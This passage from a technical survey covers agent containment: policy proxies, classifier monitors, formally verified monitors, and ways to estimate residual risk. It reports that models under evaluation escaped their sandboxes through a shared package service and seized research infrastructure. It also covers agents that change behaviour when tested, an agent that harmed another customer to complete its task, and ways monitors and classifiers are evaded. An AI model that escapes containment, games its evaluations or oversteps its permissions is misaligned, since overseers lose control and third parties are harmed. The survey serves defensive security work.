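Software did better on the same kind of problem. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent used to make each new file, much as labels do, and checks each action against the user's restrictions. When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of attacked runs with one small model, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When the record had gaps, the monitor blocked whatever it could not assess, and legitimate completion fell to 76.7%.

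### A model in place of the reviewer

When no one can write a restriction as a rule, the main alternative to a tired human reviewer is another model. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, who caught only six of the commands it missed. Adding human review of every command would have raised the rate only to 89.6%.

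Attackers can target the classifier itself. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier also blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions in real use. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of its coding agent, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

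## Making the proxy small enough to audit

Every attack in the previous section could succeed against a bug-free proxy, and real proxies also have bugs. Design review missed four in Jing's Windows gateway. Such bugs violate the correctness premise of the containment argument, which requires that the proxy enforce its policy exactly and that the model have no way to alter the proxy or the policy. Anderson's remedy was a checker small enough to analyze completely. In practice, the guarantee depends on much more code than the part that compares a request with the rules.

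### The parts that have to work

Suppose the policy permits one payment of at most $5,000, to an account in the company's vendor records. In a typical design, that rule holds only if eight parts do their jobs:

| Part | Job | Possible result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns the request into a tool name and values | The proxy checks one call and the tool runs another |
| Policy engine | Compares the call with the rules | A payment to the wrong account passes |
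| Interpreter | Runs the planner's program and works out labels | An account number from an email counts as trusted |
| Value store | Keeps untrusted values under names | The value changes after the check |
| Tool adapter | Turns the approved call into a request to the bank | The bank receives a different amount |
| Approval screen | Shows the user the exact call | The user approves something they did not see |
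| Credentials | Give the proxy access to the account | An agent that obtains them can pay without the proxy |
| Operating system | Keeps the agent out of the proxy's memory and files | The agent rewrites the policy |

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how a faulty tool description can defeat a correct check. Agenra is a policy language for agents, with a monitor that enforces it. In one test, a tool's description left out a deletion that the tool would make. The monitor made the right decision about the listed effects, but the tool then made the unlisted deletion as well.

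### How conveniences enlarge the list

The main example in *Agenra* is an agent that may send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice, once. Several features make the system more useful, and each adds something that has to work:

- **Sending part of a report.** A function picks out the public fields, and the policy labels its output "public". If the function leaves a secret in, the label does not remove it.
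- **Looking up the address during the task.** The company directory supplies Alice's address. If an attacker has changed the directory, the monitor will correctly follow its rule and send the report to the wrong person.
- **Custom checks.** Developers can add their own checks in Python, which then become part of the trusted code. Agenra's strict mode rejects policies that need them.
- **Working inside an existing agent framework.** The framework has to stop when the monitor refuses a call. If it only logs the refusal and runs the tool anyway, the monitor has no effect.

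A proxy built from a general-purpose product can contain far more code than its operators need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company let agents in some sandboxes without internet access install software through an internal package service. In July 2026, models under evaluation used flaws in that service to reach the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

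The package service was ordinary, deterministic software, but that did not make it safe. It was also a permitted way out, and it had many functions besides the one the agents needed.

OpenAI describes three changes to the architecture. It is building more isolated sandboxes for untrusted code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It has added network controls meant to prevent one compromised workload or supporting service from opening a route by itself to the internet or to other internal networks. It is also using its own models to test these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. The network controls matter most for the correctness premise, because they don't depend on the package service being free of flaws.

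### Why structured requests are easier to check

Letting an agent run shell commands is perhaps the convenience that complicates the proxy most. *Tether* illustrates the difficulty with three commands. A company wants to keep its inventory file private but lets the agent upload status reports to an outside site. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The first command is harmless, but the third, though identical, leaks the inventory.

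If the agent had separate tools for copying and uploading, each request would include its source and destination. A rule could then block the upload of any file the agent had copied from the inventory. With a single shell tool, the gateway receives each command as a line of text. A rule in Dogwood, the AWS rule language that can refer to earlier calls, would have to contain the exact copy command, and a different command with the same effect would not match.

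Even with separate tools, rules about earlier calls multiply. Dogwood keeps a record of calls but no labels on files, so its rules have to describe each possible route from the inventory to the upload. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k copies, the policy needs

m + m² + … + m^k

patterns. That is 39 patterns for three kinds of action and up to three copies, and a chain of four copies would match none of them. A broader rule could block every file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would block harmless reports too. Tether labels each file instead and passes the label on with every copy, so one rule covers a chain of any length. The policy becomes much shorter and easier to audit.

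In exchange, Tether has to work out what each command did. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records the system calls, and holds network requests at a local proxy. A component called Isolate translates this record into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". The policy engine checks these actions, and Tether keeps or discards the command's changes. The trusted computing base therefore includes the operating system kernel, the tracing tool, the file-system layer, the network proxy and Isolate, as well as the policy engine.

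Isolate also has to be conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Isolate assumes that data passed between them. A search through every file on the machine counts as reading the secret ones, even if the agent never sees their contents. In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, reads of sensitive files caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

### What a full proof costs

Testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. A computer-checked proof can show that a program matches its specification for every possible input. The best-known example for security software is seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code match their specification.

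Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into methods and tools that other projects could reuse. Counting only those 11, the proof took five times as much work as the kernel, or about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines of code. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended it to the compiled program.

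Verification probably takes less work now than it did then, because language models can write proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, since a small proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. *Tether* used a language model in this way to prove properties of its policy. People still have to read the specification, because the checker can't tell whether it states the right properties.

### Verified cores and the code around them

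Three systems from 2026 have computer-checked proofs, but none of the proofs covers the whole proxy. All three systems use Lean, a proof checker and programming language.

| System | What the proofs cover | What remains trusted or only tested |
|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Selected properties of the core that decides on each call | Python code that translates policies, passes on calls and runs tools; Lean's compiler |
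| Tether | How rules combine, and seven properties of one policy | The kernel, the tracing tool, Isolate, the file-system layer and the network proxy |
| Trident | A mathematical model of the monitor, and selected Python routines | The other Python code, the approval screen and the tools' reports |

**Agenra.** Many of Agenra's proofs concern the functions that run, not just a model of them. Python passes each tool call to a separate Lean process, which keeps the records and checks the call. Lean counts the call against any limit before Python runs the tool, so failed calls count too and the agent cannot exceed the limit by retrying. Other proofs cover one-use approvals and rules about which tool produced a value.

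No proof covers the last step, in which Python has to run exactly the call that Lean approved. The barrier between the agent and the monitor also relies on Python, and it would not stop an agent that could run arbitrary code in the same process.

The verified core is fast enough for ordinary use. Shivakumar and colleagues measured median times of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds for tasks with three to five calls, at most about twice as long as an all-Python version took. Setting up a task took another 22 milliseconds. They do not report the core's size, but they compare the code needed to connect the report task to Agenra and to CaMeL's policy engine. Agenra needed 79 lines plus 37 lines of declarations, while CaMeL needed 70 lines. The Agenra code had three branches, compared with 13 for CaMeL, so an auditor would have fewer separate cases to follow.

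A correct core also needs a sound policy, and small changes to a policy can have surprising effects. Widening a permission, for example, can block legitimate actions and allow forbidden ones. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each. Agenra searches its permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first permits one deletion of B, and the second permits one deletion of A. An administrator then widens the first to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

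Agenra can check whether a change would break an existing sequence of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test this. Agenra approved all 21 that preserved the existing sequences and none of the 30 that broke one, and a typical check took about a tenth of a second. But a change can be unsafe even if it preserves every existing sequence. For example, one such change raised a limit so that the report could be sent twice instead of once.

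Agenra can look for such problems by trying every sequence of events up to a chosen length. For the report task, this took 0.8 seconds for six events and 154 seconds for eight, so it is practical only for short tasks.

The search can find only violations that someone has defined. The first policy for the report task required the message to Alice to be public, but did not require it to come from the function that picks out the public fields. Five calls recorded in tests with agents would have passed this policy, and an added rule stopped all five. The team's simple handwritten guard would have refused them from the start. In the attack tests, one model sent unauthorised messages in 15 of 20 runs, and that guard and Agenra each reduced this to zero. The tests therefore do not show that a verified core stops more attacks than careful ordinary code, but the proofs also cover sequences of calls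 that nobody tested.

*Tether* proves that the order of the rules does not matter, that no added rule can override a refusal, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. It also proves seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in its tests, including that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. These results hold for sequences of any length.

All the proofs are about the 11 kinds of action, not the commands themselves. If Isolate misses a copy, the proofs still hold, but the policy engine uses the wrong label. The team therefore tested Isolate with randomly generated file operations. They worked out the correct labels directly, ran shell scripts that performed the same operations, and compared the results.

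In a second test, a language model tried to get past Tether. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it found. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the test had ten tasks and one attacking model. The team suggests replacing the tracing tool, which slowed the experiments considerably, but a new tool would need the same tests.

The Lean proofs for Trident, the design with three language models and a monitor, apply to a mathematical model of the monitor, while the working program is in Python. *Trident* reports that the team used Nagini, a verification tool for Python, on selected routines, including those that enforce policies, count bits and pass on labels. A bug in the rest of the program could still make it behave differently from the model, and the proofs would then not apply to it.

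Trident's monitor also does more than a simple gateway. It stores untrusted values, keeps two budgets, fills in rules during the task, and processes approvals and amendments. It checks policies with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, so a bug in Z3 could let through a policy that is too broad. These functions help Trident finish tasks that CaMeL cannot, but they add code that must be verified.

### Checking the plan before it runs

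A proxy can also do some of its checking before the first tool call. *CaMeLoT*, published in September 2026, adds such a stage to CaMeL, in which the planner writes a whole program in advance:

1. Ordinary code converts the planner's program into a finite set of states, and records which tool each state calls and whether its arguments are trusted.
2. A model checker examines every path through these states. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with language models.
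3. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of the path and can rewrite the program.
4. CaMeL runs the accepted program with its usual checks.

Because the model checker checks every path, it can test rules that no monitor of a single run can enforce. For example, a rule might require an agent to eventually resolve or pass on every security ticket it opens. CaMeLoT rejects a program if any path leaves a ticket open, but it cannot guarantee that the tools will work when the program runs.

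In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Most of the rules in this test were chosen because CaMeL could not express them, so the gap is expected. Of 28 rules written for CaMeL, CaMeLoT could fully check 22 before the run. The other six depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan.

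The conversion code and the model checker add to the software that has to work correctly, but only the new rules depend on them. A bug in either could let through a plan that leaves a ticket open, but it could not weaken CaMeL's own protection, because CaMeL still checks every call.

### Why a language model cannot be the checker

A language model used in place of much of this machinery cannot give the same guarantee, though it could judge shell commands and free text without a tracing tool or a long list of rules. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) explains why the guarantee is lost. The paper studies ChatGPT's third-party apps, which share one conversation, and considers a safer design in which each app has a separate conversation and a checker inspects whatever the app sends back.

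An operating system's kernel can mediate messages between ordinary programs by checking the sender, the recipient and the size. The contents do not affect its decision. A language model acting as the checker has to read the contents, which can then influence its verdict. Text that can mislead the agent may therefore mislead the checker too.

For example, a hotel app might return a list of hotels in Osaka with a note that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. The note could be helpful or an attempt to control later searches, and no fixed rule can distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which no known defence could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple". Ordinary code could enforce a ban on the word by searching the output for it.

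The argument applies to free text. If the app returned only a hotel number and a price in fixed fields, ordinary code could check both. The argument also shows only that a model cannot guarantee a correct verdict. It doesn't establish how often the model's verdicts are wrong.

The *Tether* team measured this by comparing its system with Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews an agent's actions. Both judged the same recorded runs, 344 with an attack and 1,590 without:

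| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

When given the policy, the model blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did. But it sometimes allowed requests to sites not on the policy's list, and it could give different verdicts on the same run. With either set of rules, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

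The comparison favours Tether in two ways. The team included only runs whose actions Tether can track, and they refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. Between 22% and 28% of the runs in the two benchmarks would need a judgement about content that Tether's rules cannot make, such as whether a change to a file the agent may edit is malicious.

### Models that can only narrow permissions

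A model can still help with such judgements if its advice can only remove permissions. Let F be the set of actions that the fixed rules permit and M the set that the model approves. If an action needs both, the proxy permits

F ∩ M

which never contains anything outside F. An attacker who deceives the model gains only what the fixed rules already allowed. In AgentBouncer, by contrast, the model can approve actions that the fixed rules do not cover. The permitted set is then closer to F ∪ M, and the guarantee depends on the model.

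According to *Trident*, the model that writes the system's policies can choose a payment rule from the administrator's library and lower the cap from $5,000 to $2,500 if the user names that amount. It cannot raise the cap or write a new payment rule, and ordinary code checks the result before the agent reads any data.

*CaMeLoT* lets a language model turn the user's request into extra requirements for the plan. The model must choose from a fixed list of forms, such as "do B only after A", and ordinary code rejects any requirement that names an unknown tool. Most of these requirements can only rule plans out. If a requirement calls for an action, the planner could add that action, but the new plan would still have to pass all the security rules.

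In *Tether*, a new rule cannot override an existing refusal, but rules written by a model can still be harmful. If a policy refuses everything its rules do not mention, a new rule can permit an action that none of the old ones covered. *Tether* also has a stronger option that lets one policy name another as a requirement. The team proved that the first policy can then never permit anything the required one refuses, whatever rules anyone adds to the first.

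Because the guarantee does not depend on the model's advice, the fixed rules have to be acceptable without it. If the rules permit payments of up to $5,000 and a model normally refuses suspicious ones, the operator still has to be able to tolerate a fraudulent payment of $5,000. A model that can only refuse can still do harm, for example by delaying a legitimate payment past its due date.

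## Estimating the risk that remains

A proof about a proxy shows that a particular harm cannot happen if certain assumptions hold. An operator deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs to know how likely the harm is and how large it could be. To estimate this, the operator can list the assumptions, identify how each could fail, and record the evidence about each possible failure and its consequence.

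### Listing the assumptions

The published list of assumptions behind the proofs in *Trident* is a good starting point for estimating the remaining risk. Among other things, the proofs assume that every tool call goes through the monitor, that tools' descriptions of their effects are accurate, and that every call the monitor admits finishes successfully. The last assumption can fail without any attacker. Trident counts its one-use payment rule as used when the payment succeeds, so if the bank made the payment but its confirmation got lost, the rule could stay open and the agent could pay the caterer twice.

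In the caterer case, Trident guarantees that the agent can pay only accounts in the vendor record, and at most $5,000 at a time. That guarantee, and the operator's willingness to rely on it, depend on at least six assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence to collect | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor is the only route to the bank | The agent's browser has a saved bank login | An inventory of the agent's connections and credentials | The whole balance |
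| The monitor enforces its rules | The unproved code has a bug | Proofs for the core, tests and outside review for the rest | The whole balance |
| The vendor record is correct | A thief has changed the caterer's account number | A log of changes, and a call to a number already on file | $5,000 |
| The bank reports every payment correctly | A confirmation gets lost | Tests with simulated faults | A duplicate payment |
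| The user examines approval requests | The user approves out of habit | Trials with planted bad requests | Whatever the root policy allows |
| Any payment of up to $5,000 is tolerable | The caterer inflates the invoice | Past invoices | The overcharge |

Suppose the operator guesses that a thief has a 1% chance of changing the record this year, and that there is a 0.1% chance of someone exploiting a forgotten route to the bank. If the account holds $200,000, the expected losses are $50 and $200, so the rarer failure deserves more attention. The chance that at least one happens is at most 1.1%, whether or not they are related. Most such figures will be guesses, but writing them down shows which ones matter.

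### What a clean test result allows

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, none of 909 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Trident. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)^909

If each trial has probability p of success, the probability of seeing no successes in about 900 independent trials falls to 5% when p is about 0.33%, so 0.33% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate after that result. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a success.

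The 909 runs may not be independent, because they reused 97 user tasks. If runs on the same task always ended the same way, there would in effect be only 97 trials, and the bound would be 3.0%. All the runs also used the same style of attack text, so they are weak evidence about other styles.

The undefended Sonnet 4.5 agent did equally well, so it gets the same bound, but its attack success rate on ReplanInject was 12.9%, about 40 times that bound. The bound is valid only for attacks drawn in the same way as AgentDojo's.

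Tests that use random attacks can understate the risk from an attacker who adapts to the defence. If one text in 10,000 gets through, a test of 909 random texts will probably find none that do, but an attacker who finds one can keep using it. On ReplanInject, with GPT-4.1 and every approval request granted, the best of the four standard attack styles succeeded against Trident 6.7% of the time. An automated search tuned against Trident did no better, at 6.3%. But a style that the team designed around Trident's approval rules reached 10.0%, so a better attack existed even though the search did not find one.

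An operator also needs to estimate how many attempts an attacker will get. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If 100 independent attempts each had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 9.5% of the time, so repetition alone could account for the increase. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early failures can reveal it.

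Repeating an attempt helps less against a fixed rule, because the rule gives the same answer to the same call in the same state. The uncertainty is whether the rule permits something harmful and whether anyone will find it. Proofs and careful review address this uncertainty more directly than a success rate does.

### Why layers may fail together

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises operators to use several overlapping controls. A second control helps less if it fails in the same cases as the first.

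Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% × 1% = 0.01% of attacks get past both. But suppose both layers rely on the same parser, and it misreads 0.5% of attacks in a way that defeats both. Then about 0.5% of attacks succeed, since the remaining failures are independent and add only about 0.0025%. That is 50 times the 0.01% expected from independent failures, and it means the second layer halves the risk instead of dividing it by 100.

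The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term is rarely known, because developers usually test each layer on all attacks rather than on those that got past the other layer. Anthropic's trial of the classifier for its coding agent is an exception. The testers refused 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only six of the roughly 116 that the classifier missed. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

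Defences can also fail together because they rest on the same assumption. In a February 2026 exercise, Anthropic found that a researcher could trick an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's model-level defences all relied on the user's own instructions being legitimate, so another defence of that kind would have added little. Blocking outgoing traffic or access to the credentials file would have worked, because neither block depends on who made the request.

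The agents in the OpenAI incident ran in separate sandboxes but escaped through a package service they shared. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that they also used the service as a message board to divide up work. More sandboxes connected to the same service would not have helped.

One layer of defense can weaken another. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also keeps out the software that companies use to monitor their computers for attacks. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

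### Limiting the size of a loss

Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from its "blast radius", the damage it could do. It says better training has made failures less likely, but that they could do more damage as agents gain abilities and access. In April 2026 the company judged the possible damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great to release it.

For payments, the largest possible loss is easy to estimate:

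maximum loss = cap per payment × payments per hour × hours the credential works

With a cap of $5,000 per payment, a maximum of two payments an hour and a credential that expires after an hour, the most that can be paid out is $10,000. If the credential lasts 30 days, the most is $7.2 million, or the account balance if that is smaller.

These limits are most useful when something other than the proxy enforces them. A bug in the proxy that lets the agent pay the wrong account might also disable the proxy's own spending cap, but a daily limit at the bank would still apply. The operator could also give the agent a separate account with little money in it.

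Narrow access limits losses that can't be measured in money. In one reported attack on Cowork, a planted file led the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The network filter had to allow traffic to that service, so it didn't stop the theft, but the agent could reach only the folder the user had shared. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, which receives only a limited token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's other access. Anthropic has since added a proxy that rejects requests made with anyone else's key.

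Some actions cannot be undone. Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can edit files but not delete them, although an edit can also destroy information if there is no backup. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list, without its user's approval, to get what the user had asked for. The agent could not reverse the removal. In the caterer case, a bank that holds new payments for a day would give someone time to cancel a bad one. Nothing can recall the attendee list once an outsider has read it, so the best protection is to withhold the list from tasks that do not need it.

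Actions needed for recovery also require the proxy's approval. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which Claude Code's automatic classifier allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. Operators should therefore test whether someone can still shut down and repair the system when the proxy is refusing calls.

### Which guarantees survive a hostile planner

The estimates so far mostly concern outsiders who deceive the agent. If the planner itself has harmful aims, some guarantees still protect the user, while others remain true but no longer help much:

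| Guarantee | Protection if the planner is hostile |
|---|---|
| Every executed call passes the administrator's root policy (Trident) | Remains |
| Every effect leaving the virtual machine passes the monitor (Kairos) | Remains, but the planner may persuade a model that judges the effect |
| Secret data goes only to permitted readers (secrecy labels) | Remains for direct copies, but the planner may signal through its choice of actions |
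| Outside text cannot add an action to the plan (CaMeL) | Little, because the planner can write a harmful plan |
| Outside text can select only a limited number of courses of action (Trident) | Little, because the planner does not need outside text |
| Important values come from trusted sources (integrity labels) | Little, unless a rule requires a specific source, because values the planner invents count as trusted |

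In the caterer case, a hostile planner still could not pay an account missing from the vendor record. But Trident skips user approval when all of a call's inputs are trusted, so the planner could repeatedly pay vendors in the record unless the root policy limits the number or total of payments. An estimate for this threat has to assume the planner pays out as much as the root policy allows, even if the task's own rules allow only one payment.

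Test results are also weaker evidence when the planner is hostile. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass any number of trials, so the 95% bound would not apply to its behaviour in use.

Everything in the table also assumes that the planner cannot compromise the monitor or the systems beneath it. Trident's proofs, for example, do not cover attacks on the operating system. A public dispute began in 2026 over how safe that assumption is for highly capable agents.

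### The dispute over sandboxing capable agents

In late September, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to referee this dispute after agents at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes. The published arguments differ partly because they concern different kinds of failure.

Many security practitioners blame poor practice for the incident, and *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that this is the dominant reaction among technologists outside AI. The facts Green recounts support this view. A team at OpenAI saw an agent posting messages in late May but did nothing. The company responded in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package service, and then rebuilt the machine without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. On this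 view, OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm by acting on the warning and installing the update, so the incident does not show that well-run containment fails.

Willison considers a sandbox the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker, because filters and approvals inside the agent can fail. The sandbox should have restricted network access, monitoring and no exposed credentials. This argument for choosing a sandbox over the alternatives holds even if the sandbox can be broken.

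Trail of Bits, a security company, makes the most direct argument against relying on virtual machines. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes its conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. In the company's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out often enough to convince the tester. Virtual machines contain a lot of code that such an agent can attack, and even an ordinary feature like a display adds more. If Trail of Bits is right, a company could follow standard practice and still lose control of its agent.

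Many AI safety researchers draw a broader conclusion. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these researchers believe that agents will learn to reason covertly and alignment will become harder, so more capable agents will cause more frequent and more damaging incidents. In the strongest form of this argument, a particular flaw was avoidable, but defenders must keep finding such flaws before an increasingly skilled adversary does, unless the agent has no harmful aims.

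Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the other agents did. Personal agents that exchange email or edit shared documents have similar channels, so Green argues that a malicious instruction could spread among them like a computer worm. This could happen even if every sandbox worked perfectly, because the agents are allowed to send messages as part of their jobs. Nobody had seen such a worm in the wild when Green wrote the essay.

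Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the OpenAI incident, but they do not consider controlling agents a solved problem. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest in research, usable tools and organisational change, and they expect additional money to achieve more in control than in alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

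The Trail of Bits result is strong evidence against using an ordinary virtual machine as the only barrier to an agent with advanced hacking skills. It does not show whether a much smaller barrier would hold. Vercel's bounty programme gives some reason for caution, since it exposed a flaw in the Linux software beneath microVMs built for isolation. The practitioners' argument about the OpenAI incident is convincing, but it relies on hindsight. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in their only permitted exit, which patching known flaws would not have fixed.

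The containment argument assumes that nothing the model does can alter the proxy. This assumption is more likely to fail the better the model is at finding bugs, so an operator who installs a stronger model needs to revise the risk estimate. A smaller proxy, faster repairs, and using capable models to find bugs before the untrusted model does all make failure less likely. Nobody has yet measured whether improvements in models do more to help attack the proxy or to help secure it.

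Green's argument would matter even if software had no bugs, because it concerns effects that the policy permits. Some designs allow agents to exchange only values in fixed fields, but people generally want their agents to read ordinary email.

### Official guidance on accepting the risk

Under official guidance, a named person has to own the remaining risk. David C advises organisations to manage prompt injection through design and operation, and to distrust any product claimed to stop it. The article also cites a simple rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. An agent that had read the caterer's email could then do only what the caterer may do, so it could send an invoice but not pay one. The rule is much stricter than Trident, which lets the email influence a payment within limits.

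The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They recommend classifying each action by its possible impact, likelihood and whether it can be reversed, then choosing safeguards to match. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and access should grow in stages as experience accumulates.

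The agencies warn that results from current tests can change with small differences in wording and reflect only part of real use. They say such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until testing methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. That would exclude the caterer request, which involves a payment and colleagues' dietary and access needs. Industry practice is already less cautious. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that it would have rejected this level of access a year earlier.

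Neither document sets a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so each owner has to choose one. For the caterer task, the owner might accept a possible loss of $5,000 to an approved vendor but no disclosure of the attendee list. The owner could record the evidence for each assumption and require a new review whenever the model, tools or policy change. David C concludes that a task may not be a good use of a language model if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
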